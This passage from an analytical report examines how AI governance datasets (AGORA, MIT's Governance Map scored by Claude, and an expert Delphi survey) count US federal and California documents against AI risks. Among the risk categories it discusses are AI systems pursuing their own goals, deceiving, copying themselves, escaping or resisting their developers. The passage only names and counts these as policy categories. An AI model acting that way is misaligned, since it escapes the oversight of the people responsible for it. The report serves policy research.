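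By contrast, the annotators were strict about risks. The act names discrimination and privacy, but neither got a tag. AGORA's bias code applies when a document "governs" bias, and teaching officials that bias exists doesn't govern it. This explains the missing tags better than the rule against tagging preambles does, since the act names both risks in its operative text.

That is a reasonable distinction, but another record suggests that it is a fine one. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VIII, Section 801* requires military procurement chiefs to report on how they handle five kinds of risk, one of which includes complications from systems that use machine learning to keep changing their own performance. That reporting requirement was enough for a reliability tag, although the law that made officials learn about several risks got no tag for any of them.

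If the annotators had treated the training act the same way, the counts for bias, privacy, reliability and safety might each have been one higher. A few decisions like this would hardly affect the count for security, but they could change the order of the tags at the bottom of the list.

### Where catastrophic risk is hidden

AGORA has no tag for catastrophe, so the ranking can at best set a rough upper limit on how many documents address mass-casualty misuse. That limit is the number tagged for safety or for harm to health, and it is very loose because those tags also cover matters such as children's cognitive development.

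The limit doesn't apply to every provision that bears on catastrophe. The guidance on protecting advanced AI from hostile states could matter a great deal if such a state wanted to use a dangerous model without its developer's safeguards. But it has the same cybersecurity tag as a provision on evaluating security products for the Defense Department's mobile devices, which the Observatory uses as an example of the tag. The passage the Observatory quotes from the mobile device provision doesn't mention AI.

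Loss of control is even harder to find. The closest match among the Observatory's examples is guidance on human oversight of AI systems, which it lists under harm to health or safety. But a provision could count as human oversight whether it is about keeping a person in charge of a drone strike or keeping a highly capable model from escaping its developer, which are quite different problems.

On the Observatory's reading, Congress has enacted a law on one catastrophic risk, AI-enabled biological attacks, in the biodefence section. But the section only requires the Defense Department to review its own work, and does not limit what any AI developer may build or release. AGORA marks the section as applying primarily to the government, along with the training act, the deepfake research law and the NSA guidance.

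### Eight California laws

State laws more often set rules for companies and individuals. The Emerging Technology Observatory also counted tags on the eight California AI laws from 2024 that were then in AGORA, and the ranking was quite different.

| | Congress, 147 documents | California, 8 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Leading risk factor | Security | Transparency |
| Next risk factors | Reliability, then safety | Safety and privacy |
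| Leading strategies | Studies, support, evaluations, governance development, convening | Disclosure, then evaluation |

Privacy moves up and security drops out of the leading group, partly because of who has to comply. One of the eight, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The federal documents rarely place such requirements on private companies. But the difference is not simply between private and public conduct, since SB 896 deals with the state government's own use of generative AI and SB 1288 requires new educational materials about AI.

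Transparency's first place may also reflect the remedy legislators chose more than the danger they had in mind. A law that makes a company reveal something about its AI system can easily receive both the transparency tag and the disclosure tag. People may want to know what data a model was trained on because they worry about copyright, privacy or bias, and the transparency tag doesn't record which. If disclosure is the easiest requirement to pass, transparency will rank first regardless of which harms worry legislators most.

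Eight laws, each 12.5% of the sample, can only illustrate a possible pattern, and the Observatory calls them a small window into California's legislative activity. AGORA lacked ten other AI laws from that year, more than it included. If three of the eight carried a privacy tag, the share among all 18 could be anywhere from 17% to 72%, depending on the other ten. At least one of the missing laws, AB 1008, would probably have raised the privacy total, since it extends existing privacy protections to AI systems. Margins of error wouldn't help much, because the eight laws are not a random sample.

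Counting only enacted laws also leaves out SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of powerful models to be able to shut them down, a fairly direct safeguard against loss of control. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, relied more on transparency.

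## 684 US federal documents recoded against 24 AI risks

AGORA's tags don't separate a law on engineered pandemics from a law on delivery drones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has recoded the whole archive using a different list of risks, which MIT researchers drew up. Its AI Governance Map uses a language model instead of AGORA's annotators to score each document on each of the list's 24 risks. The list has separate entries for weapons, dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

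The most detailed results so far concern US federal documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Ho Ting Hung and colleagues, uses the scores for 684 of them to count how many mention each risk and how many set out measures against it.

### Where the 24 risks come from

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, made the list by combining other researchers' lists. They searched academic databases for published classifications of AI risk, asked the people who wrote them to suggest others, and followed up references, which gave them 1,612 risks from 65 classifications. They then sorted the risks into an existing scheme that seemed to fit, revising it wherever a risk had no place until it could hold the whole collection. The resulting scheme has seven broad domains, divided into 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's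 *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the collection has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 classifications.

AGORA's harm codes grew out of incident reports, but a list based on researchers' worries can include harms that nobody has seen yet, such as the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

Eight of the 24 subdomains fall within the four broad groups of catastrophic and systemic risk, privacy, bias and reliability.

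| Group | Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic and systemic | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | People using AI to write malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm |
| Catastrophic and systemic | Dangerous capabilities | AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves |
| Catastrophic and systemic | AI pursuing its own goals | AI systems acting against human goals or values, or against ethical standards |
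| Catastrophic and systemic | Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures among AI systems that interact |
| Privacy | Compromise of privacy | AI systems leaking personal data or inferring it without consent |
| Bias | Unfair discrimination | Unequal treatment based on race, gender or similar characteristics |
| Bias | Unequal performance across groups | Systems that work less well for some groups than for others |
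| Reliability | Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions |

The other 16 include toxic content, scams, job losses, environmental harm and attacks on AI systems.

This list separates attacks on AI systems from attacks that people carry out with them, which AGORA's security tag can combine. But neither isolates catastrophes. The list's weapons subdomain covers malware and battlefield robots as well as biological weapons, so a bill about ordinary cybercrime could count under it.

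The weapons and dangerous capabilities categories also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed experts using the same list, places a harm under weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. The paper concedes that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both.

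Slattery and colleagues avoided double counting by assigning each risk to its most relevant subdomain. The Governance Map scores each document on all 24 subdomains separately, so one bill about AI and biological weapons can count toward two totals.

### Testing the model on six documents

Scoring 1,000 documents against 24 risks takes 24,000 decisions on risk alone. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted a way to use a language model for this work. The team, which included two CSET researchers, first gave six documents from several US jurisdictions to five language models and six human reviewers, as CSET describes. The team compared the models' costs and how well the models and reviewers agreed, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best performer. Claude then scored more than 950 documents. An April 2026 update took the total past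 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

The pilot covered only six documents. If everyone scored all 24 risks, each reader made 144 decisions, and few of those can have involved the rarest risks. The pilot could show which of five models agreed best with people on common subjects, but it could show little about how well any of them recognizes a rare one, such as a provision on AI systems colluding with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its patterns as indicative and corrects the tool through spot-checks while a systematic validation study continues.

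The scale has three points:

- **1 (none).** The document doesn't mention the risk at all.
- **2 (minimal).** The document mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures against it.
- **3 (good).** The document describes comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which typically take up at least a paragraph.

The scale originally had five points. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the April update in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that the team reduced it to three to improve reliability and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

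The rubric leaves a gap between minimal and good coverage. For example, a one-sentence bill forbidding AI systems to launch nuclear weapons would be too specific to count as minimal, but it would lack the paragraph of comprehensive procedures required for good coverage.

Users can look up each document's scores in the document view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map. Two provisions discussed earlier show roughly where the line between "minimal" and "good" coverage should fall, based on the rubric rather than Claude's scores. The biodefence section of the 2025 defence act, which has a single phrase on AI and biological attacks, looks like minimal coverage of weapons. California's SB 53 should score "good" for dangerous capabilities because of the duties it places on large developers.

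Claude's scores also differ from AGORA's tags in what they count as addressing a risk. Under MIT's rubric, a brief mention is enough for a score of 2, so the AI Training Act would probably count towards both discrimination and privacy, although AGORA's annotators tagged it for neither. The rubric also lacks AGORA's rule against tagging preambles and findings. A bill that funds a scholarship but warns of AI-enabled pandemics in its findings could therefore count as mentioning weapons.

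For these reasons, the number of mentions is a generous measure. Documents with good coverage of a risk are closer to what most people would mean by laws that address it.

### The governance-failure error

In the first round, according to CSET, documents most often covered governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts attacks on AI systems first, followed by governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort received the least coverage in both rounds.

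Transparency fell from third place to fifth, although the archive had grown only a little. The new scale and prompts probably contributed more to this drop than the new documents did. The bottom of the ranking seems more robust, since the same three risks were there before and after the change.

Governance failure's high ranking may be a mistake. MIT defines this risk as inadequate rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. A law that sets up an oversight board addresses that risk only loosely, and almost every document in a governance archive sets up some kind of governance. In an earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that the model's understanding of the category was "not correct enough" to support the conclusion that it was among the most covered. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, broad phrases such as "risk management" could be enough to trigger the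 error.

Under the rubric that Hung and colleagues print, a description of governance structures doesn't count toward governance failure unless the document explains how those structures might fail. Claude still found governance failure in 267 of the 684 federal documents (39%) and gave 107 of them a score of good, more than for any other risk. It is hard to believe that 107 federal documents contain detailed measures against inadequate regulation when only 73 contain detailed measures against attacks on AI systems.

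Hung and colleagues nevertheless list governance in their abstract among the risks that receive more attention. They don't show that the new prompts solved the problem. The map still includes a general warning that the model tends to mark risks as covered wherever governance language appears, so it is safer to ignore this row.

Competitive dynamics may have a similar problem, although the MIT team doesn't say so. This is the risk that a race between companies or countries leads developers to release unsafe systems. It was tagged in 251 documents (37%), but only 41 of them have good coverage. Members of Congress often talk about staying ahead of China in AI, and a model could easily mistake a bill meant to help the United States win the race for one that addresses the dangers of racing.

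### The federal counts

The 684 documents come from federal authorities and had their last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They include executive actions, agency documents, and bills that never passed. The 147 pieces of enacted law that Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam counted would make up about a fifth of a corpus this size.

Hung and colleagues report two measures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those mentioning documents that have good coverage. If $N$ is the number of documents, $m$ the number that mention a risk and $g$ the number with good coverage, then

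$$\text{breadth} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{g}{m}, \qquad \text{breadth} \times \text{depth} = \frac{g}{N}.$$

The product is the share of the whole corpus with good coverage of the risk. The table gives the main results, with breadth calculated from the published counts.

| Risk | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
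| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |
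| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

Weapons and privacy show why mentions and good coverage should be read together. Far more documents mention privacy than weapons, but each has good coverage in 48 documents (7% of the corpus). Privacy often comes up only in passing, while documents that mention weapons or cyberattacks are more likely to address them.

Most mentions of any risk are brief. Across all 24 risks, the published counts add up to 2,628 mentions, or about 3.8 risks per document, and only 30% come with good coverage. No risk reaches a depth of 50%. Exposure to toxic content comes closest at 45%, but that figure is based on only 17 of 38 documents. If Claude had rated three of the others slightly higher, it would have exceeded 50%. Hung and colleagues advise caution about depth where few documents mention a risk.

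Depth measures how much detail a document contains, not whether its provisions work. As the paper also points out, low depth doesn't prove that a law is weak. Short provisions leave room to adapt, and a regulator may fill in the details later. A document can also describe at length a procedure that nobody could carry out.

Attacks on AI systems came first among the risks, as security did in AGORA's own tags for Congress. Claude found national security in 415 of the 684 documents, more than any of the other 13 sectors it looked for. The corpus still contains many short excerpts from defence acts, each counted the same as a major executive order.

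Bills distort the totals in other ways. Among documents in the whole archive that would be legally binding, 43% are enacted law, 46% are defunct and the rest are still proposals, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A bill reintroduced in the next Congress can presumably count twice, and so can matching bills in the House and Senate. Hung and colleagues don't divide their counts by legislative status, so we can't tell from the table how many of the 48 documents with detailed treatment of weapons became law. They describe the counts as a measure of "documentary attention", which seems more accurate than treating them as a measure of legal protection.

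### Two definitions in the wrong place

In the appendix where Hung and colleagues list their counts, the definitions of subdomains 4.2 and 4.3 are swapped, which complicates the weapons figure. The row for 4.2 is named "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", but its definition covers cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass harm. The row for 4.3 is named for cyberattacks and weapons, but its definition covers scams, blackmail and plagiarism.

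A change in MIT's numbering probably explains this. Slattery and colleagues number weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative now has them the other way round. Someone may have matched names from the new list to definitions from the old one.

What matters is whether the counts belong to the names or to the definitions, which the paper doesn't make clear.

| | If the counts follow the names | If the counts follow the definitions |
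|---|---|---|
| Weapons: mentions | 112 | 160 |
| Weapons: good coverage | 48 | 62 |
| Weapons: depth | 43% | 39% |
| Fraud: mentions | 160 | 112 |
| Fraud: good coverage | 62 | 48 |

The names are the more natural guide, since Hung and colleagues use them throughout their discussion. There is weak evidence against this reading: they report that only 20% of the documents in the fraud row mention the finance sector, compared with 14% of all 684 documents, and laws about scams might be expected to mention banks and insurers more often. The evidence is weak because the fraud category also covers sexual deepfakes and cheating in education, which have little to do with finance.

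Claude may have scored the documents using the mismatched names and definitions, which would be worse. Neither row would then measure a single risk cleanly, and switching the labels would not fix the counts. The MIT team could settle this by publishing the prompt with the scores.

If the error is only in the labels, the main comparison holds, and federal documents treat weapons and cyberattacks in detail at least as often as privacy. Either 48 or 62 documents have good coverage of weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 48 for privacy. The comparison with discrimination on depth of coverage is less certain, because weapons and cyberattacks are level on one reading and slightly behind on the other.

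### Mass harm, privacy and bias

Unfair discrimination has good coverage in 37 documents, fewer than weapons on either reading. This doesn't show that federal documents deal with mass harm more often than with bias, because MIT splits bias between two subdomains, unfair discrimination and unequal performance. A document on hiring software that works badly for older applicants might count under either or both. The number of documents that cover bias well is therefore between 37, if the two subdomains overlap as much as possible, and 69, if they don't overlap at all.

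The same problem applies to catastrophic and systemic risks, which cover four subdomains. Hung and colleagues don't publish the overlaps, so one can only calculate the smallest and largest possible totals for each group. The ranges below assume that the subdomain name given with the weapons counts is correct.

| Group | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 261 | 71 |
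| Privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Catastrophic and systemic risks | 123–282 | 48–99 |
| Bias | 87–171 | 37–69 |

The low end is probably more accurate for bias, because a document on discriminatory software would tend to discuss both unequal treatment and unequal accuracy. The weapons and dangerous capabilities categories must also overlap a good deal, since the definition of dangerous capabilities includes weapons development and cyberattacks.

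Despite these uncertainties, at least as many documents give good coverage to some catastrophic or systemic risk as to privacy. More documents mention privacy than bias, regardless of the overlap. Catastrophic risks probably receive detailed coverage in more documents than bias does, but the figures needed to confirm this are missing.

This doesn't fit the expectation that government documents almost entirely neglect catastrophic risks, but it also doesn't show that 48 or more documents contain serious protection against mass death. The weapons category includes rules on malware and autonomous weapons, and a federal document may describe in detail how an agency should study a threat without restricting what anyone builds. Because AGORA excludes general laws, the counts may also understate protection against bias, a point Hung and colleagues make about finance and health care.

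### Little on misalignment or interacting systems

The catastrophic total comes mostly from misuse and dangerous capabilities. Only 38 documents mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, which researchers call misalignment, and ten of those give it good coverage. Three times as many mention dangerous capabilities.

Even 38 may be too many. MIT's definition of the risk includes AI systems that conflict with "ethical standards", so a statement that government AI should respect American values could conceivably count. The model is also known to overreport coverage, which would push the number up.

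The coding could also miss relevant documents. As with AGORA's harm codes, a bill that required developers to keep a working off switch without saying why might score 1 on misalignment. Some such provisions may appear under loss of human agency and autonomy, a subdomain about people handing over important decisions to AI. In this subdomain, 64 documents mention the risk and 16 have good coverage. Adding the two subdomains and assuming no overlap gives at most 102 documents that mention anything like loss of control, and at most 26 that treat it in detail. Many of those would concern ordinary cases, such as an official who relies on software to decide benefit claims.

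When federal documents raise misalignment, they cover it in as much depth as they do privacy (26% for both). Misalignment gets detailed treatment less often because so few documents raise it.

Multi-agent risks barely appear, with nine mentions and only one document that covers them well. Hung and colleagues suggest that the subject is too new and technical for legislators, and that it is still unclear who is accountable when AI agents cause harm. They argue more generally that risks receive detailed treatment when they fit an existing regulatory category, as privacy and security do. That would help to explain why weapons are covered better than misalignment. Governments have long had agencies and rules for dangerous weapons and computer crime and can extend these to AI, but no agency has decades of experience with software that resists its developer.

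No document in the corpus mentions AI welfare. The model is known to over-detect risks, so this zero is more believable than most of its other counts.

Several socioeconomic risks get nearly as little coverage as multi-agent risks. Environmental harm has 38 mentions, as many as misalignment, but only two documents with good coverage. The concentration of power among those who control AI has 21 mentions and one document with good coverage. Sixteen documents mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, but none treats it in detail. Not all the risks that federal documents neglect are speculative, since data centres already use a great deal of electricity.

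### Federal documents beside the research literature

To judge whether these numbers are low, readers can compare them with the research that produced the list of risks. Slattery and colleagues report what share of their 65 classifications covers each subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes the team's separate tool for similar comparisons, which shows the academic literature, reported incidents and governance documents for each risk in one place.

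| Risk | Research classifications that cover it | Federal documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% |
| Compromise of privacy | 59% | 27% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 6% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 37% | 49% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 18% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 1% |
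| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0% |

Most risks should have a lower share among federal documents than among classifications of AI risks. A classification is meant to list many risks, and the average one covers eight of the 24. The average federal document mentions only 3.8, since a bill on deepfakes has no reason to discuss robots. A risk that drew the same relative attention in both would therefore appear about half as often in federal documents.

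Privacy follows that pattern closely. Misalignment falls much more steeply, appearing about one-eighth as often, and unfair discrimination appears about one-fifth as often. The weapons count falls more than the privacy count if it follows the category's name, and about as much if it follows the definition. Dangerous capabilities and robustness do better than average.

Federal documents mention attacks on AI systems more often than the research classifications do. The same is true of only two other risks, governance failure and competitive dynamics, and their counts are the hardest to trust. Federal authorities therefore seem to have a real preference for protecting AI systems from attack, though AGORA's many defence provisions surely contribute to this emphasis.

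Of the risks in the table, misalignment and discrimination fall the most from the classifications to the federal documents, apart from AI welfare, which the federal documents don't mention at all. This is some evidence against both the view that the government has overlooked present harms in favour of remote dangers and the opposite view. The comparison is rough, because people coded the classifications and a model scored the federal documents.

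## The same federal documents set beside expert ratings of risk

Only nine of the 684 federal documents mention multi-agent risks. Whether nine is too few depends on how serious those risks are and how much attention they deserve, and a count can't settle either question.

Hung and colleagues' *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* uses expert opinion as its standard. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had already asked 272 specialists how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each of the same 24 risks. Claude scored the federal documents for the same 14 sectors, so the ratings and the counts use matching categories.

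### How the experts rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues ran the survey as a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw the whole panel's answers, read other people's reasons and could revise their ratings. The participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds.

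Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030, and did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies carry on as they are, with no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

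Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These figures are less extreme than they sound, because a single bad hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. An expert who expected large financial losses but few deaths could still have assigned points to "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to quantify.

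The panel may also be more worried than other specialists. Some participants nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own field. Experts on a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a loose test, since an estimate of 20% would pass it against a forecast of 2%.

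MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the probabilities, because the categories overlap and the risks aren't independent. For example, treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at $1-0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team isn't saying "these things are definitely going to happen". The ratings are better evidence of what specialists want others to take seriously than of how often disasters will occur.

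### The experts' worst risks in the federal documents

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The last two columns come from Hung and colleagues' counts.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Federal documents that mention it | Rank by mentions, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 18% | 9th |
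| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 37% | 4th |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 16% | 10th |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3% | 21st |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 13% | 11th |

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. Federal documents mention these five risks about as often as other risks, with an average of 120 documents per risk compared with 110 across all 24. Without competitive dynamics, whose count Claude may have inflated, the average for the other four falls to 87. If the counts for weapons and fraud are swapped, that average would be 99.

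The gap between expert concern and coverage in federal documents is widest for power centralization. When experts could name up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%, but only 21 federal documents mention it.

Coverage is similarly split among the five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while inequality and unemployment, and power centralization, were each at 11%. Of the 684 documents, 40 have good coverage of dangerous capabilities and 48 of weapons and cyberattacks. Each of the other three risks has good coverage in at most ten. The environmental rating comes from the smallest panel, so it should carry less weight.

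Hung and colleagues' point about existing regulatory categories may help explain the split, and TechTarget makes a similar argument about familiar security threats. One of its examples is an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The order was issued too late to be included in the 684 documents.

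A severe risk doesn't necessarily need more legislation, however. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and a law may do little about some serious risks. The difference between the two scenarios is arguably a better guide to where new rules would help. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for AI pursuing its own goals, which ended at 9%. But this difference is also ambiguous, because the risks that started highest had the most room to fall.

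### Turning ratings into a divergence score

Hung and colleagues' main comparison uses the experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and leaves out severity and probability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure, meaning how much people and operations depend on AI, and sensitivity, meaning how much harm they would suffer if the hazard occurred. A sector can therefore be extremely vulnerable to a hazard that experts consider unlikely.

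To compare a rating with a document count, Hung and colleagues first rescale it to run from 0 to 1. They then take all the documents that mention the risk, find the share that also mention the sector, and subtract that share from the rescaled rating. For a rating $r$ and a share $s$, the result, which they call attention divergence, is

$$\frac{r-1}{4} - s.$$

A positive result means that vulnerability exceeds attention, and a negative one means the reverse.

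For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, a rating of 5, which becomes 1. Of the 160 documents counted under fraud, about 32 (20%) also mention finance. The divergence is $1-0.20=0.80$.

The unresolved mix-up between the fraud and weapons categories affects this example too. Saeri and colleagues use the older numbering, so anyone who matched the two datasets by number would have compared ratings for one risk with documents about the other. The high rating for finance is plausible because they separately name fraud as one of the sector's main weaknesses, but the 20% figure may be for documents about weapons.

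A second score, the integrated governance divergence, also accounts for how detailed the documents are. Hung and colleagues replace the share with the geometric mean of share and depth. Depth is the proportion of documents with good coverage among those that mention both the risk and the sector. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two values, so it falls below their ordinary average when they differ. A share of 0.8 and a depth of 0.2 give 0.4 rather than 0.5.

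If depth were zero, the product would be zero as well, however many documents mentioned the sector. To prevent this, Hung and colleagues set a floor of 0.1, so that a depth of $D$ becomes $0.1+0.9D$. The second score is then

$$\frac{r-1}{4} - \sqrt{s\,(0.1+0.9D)}.$$

For fraud and finance, we can approximate $D$ with the depth for fraud as a whole, 38.8%, which is almost identical to the 38.7% for finance as a whole. The adjusted depth is then $0.1+0.9\times0.388$, or about 0.45. Coverage is $\sqrt{0.20\times0.45}$, or about 0.30, and the divergence is 0.70.

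Finance now looks better covered than it did before, although most of the documents on fraud lack detail. Coverage is now the geometric mean of the share and the adjusted depth, which always lies between the two. Adding depth therefore raises coverage when the adjusted depth is higher than the share, as it does for finance, and lowers coverage when it is lower.

National security is the opposite case. Of the documents that mention false information, 44% also mention national security. If the sector's rating is 5, the first score is 0.56. The second is about 0.61, using the overall depth for false information, 27.5%, as a stand-in. Switching from the first score to the second can therefore make a rarely mentioned sector look better and a frequently mentioned one look worse, even if both have shallow coverage.

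### Finance, health care and government

Hung and colleagues give each sector a single score by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The main results concern four sectors.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Depth | Experts' view of its vulnerability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% | Extreme for 17 of 24 risks | Largest on attention alone; in the top two with depth |
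| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% | High | In the top two with depth |
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% | Among the highest | Wider with depth |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% | Above 4 for only three risks | Among the smallest on attention alone |

Finance has the clearest gap. In each of the seven broad domains of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents mention it. Burnham reports that concerns about finance include fraud, market manipulation, privacy breaches and failures that could spread to the wider economy. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

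The federal documents cover health care in the same depth as finance, but with nearly twice as many mentions. The experts gave health care a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, partly because medical mistakes injure people immediately.

The federal documents often mention national security, but not always in connection with the risks that experts associate with it. Experts agreed that national security is among the sectors most vulnerable to false information, yet fewer than half of the documents on that risk mention the sector. Hung and colleagues note that some relevant documents may be classified and therefore missing from AGORA.

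Public administration appears in more than half of the documents in every domain. Agencies are experimenting with AI themselves, and rules may help them use it responsibly, so Hung and colleagues don't conclude that public administration has too many rules.

### Why most scores are positive

Subtracting a share of documents from a rating is strange because the two measure different things. A rating of 3, "moderately vulnerable", becomes 0.5, so the divergence reaches zero only if half of all documents on the risk mention the sector. For a rating of 5, every document would have to mention it, so if banking were rated 5 for a risk that includes sexual deepfakes, a bill on those deepfakes would have to mention banks.

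The average federal document mentions just under four of the 14 sectors, or 28%, according to the published counts. If experts had rated every sector moderately vulnerable to every risk, the typical divergence would still be about 0.22. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most of these scores are positive "by construction", and ask readers to treat them as a relative ranking of sectors, not as the size of any gap.

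Squaring is a problem even for the ranking, because it removes the minus signs. A sector with a divergence of +0.3 on every risk gets the same combined score, 0.3, as a sector with −0.3 on every risk, although by this standard the first gets too little attention and the second too much. For example, when experts rate public administration 3 for some risk and more than half of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the excess attention adds to its score.

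It matters much less for finance, whose ratings are mostly 5 and whose shares are low, so nearly all its divergences must be positive. Squaring also gives extra weight to large divergences. For example, two divergences of 0.4 combine to 0.4, but one of 0.8 and one of zero combine to 0.57.

The treatment of AI welfare is harder to defend. No document mentions it, so each sector's share is zero divided by zero. Hung and colleagues count the whole vulnerability rating as a gap, although Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main results because experts had interpreted the question inconsistently. Removing AI welfare changes little, and finance still has the largest divergence on attention alone. Lowering the depth floor from 0.1 to 0.05 swaps health care and national security, so health care's position is less secure.

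Comparing ranks is cruder, but it avoids subtracting unlike quantities. Experts place finance among the three most vulnerable sectors overall, but it ranks tenth of 14 by number of federal documents, while health care ranks seventh. The finding on finance therefore doesn't depend on the formula, but the case that federal documents neglect health care is weaker.

### Protection that the scores miss

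A law can protect a sector without mentioning it. Suppose Congress made it a crime to steal money with a cloned voice, in a bill that didn't mention banks or insurers. Banks would be better protected, but finance's measured divergence would grow slightly, because the number of fraud documents would rise from 160 to 161 while the number that also mention finance stayed the same.

The omission of older laws is a larger problem. Hung and colleagues point out that finance and health care are already heavily regulated, mostly by general laws that AGORA excludes. Defrauding a bank, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Existing law therefore probably addresses much of the risk in the example with a divergence of 0.80.

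Hung and colleagues answer that AI may create problems in these sectors that general rules don't fully address, such as decisions nobody can explain and manipulation by algorithms. That is plausible, so the finance result is a good reason to investigate further. But to show an actual gap in protection, researchers would have to check banking, insurance and medical law against the same 24 risks, which Hung and colleagues leave to future research.

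## EU, US and Chinese rules and company policies sorted into one list of risks

The counts so far used lists of risks taken from a NIST framework, incident reports and other researchers' classifications. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead built their list from the rules themselves. They read government and company documents line by line, wrote down the risks named in them and sorted these into a taxonomy. This let them compare the EU, the US and China, which is hard to do with AGORA because most of its documents are American.

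### Building a list from the documents

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues used eight government documents and 16 company policies. The EU documents are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the only US document is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The five Chinese documents cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, ethics reviews and generative AI. The company policies come from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu, and are mostly rules about what customers may not do with a model.

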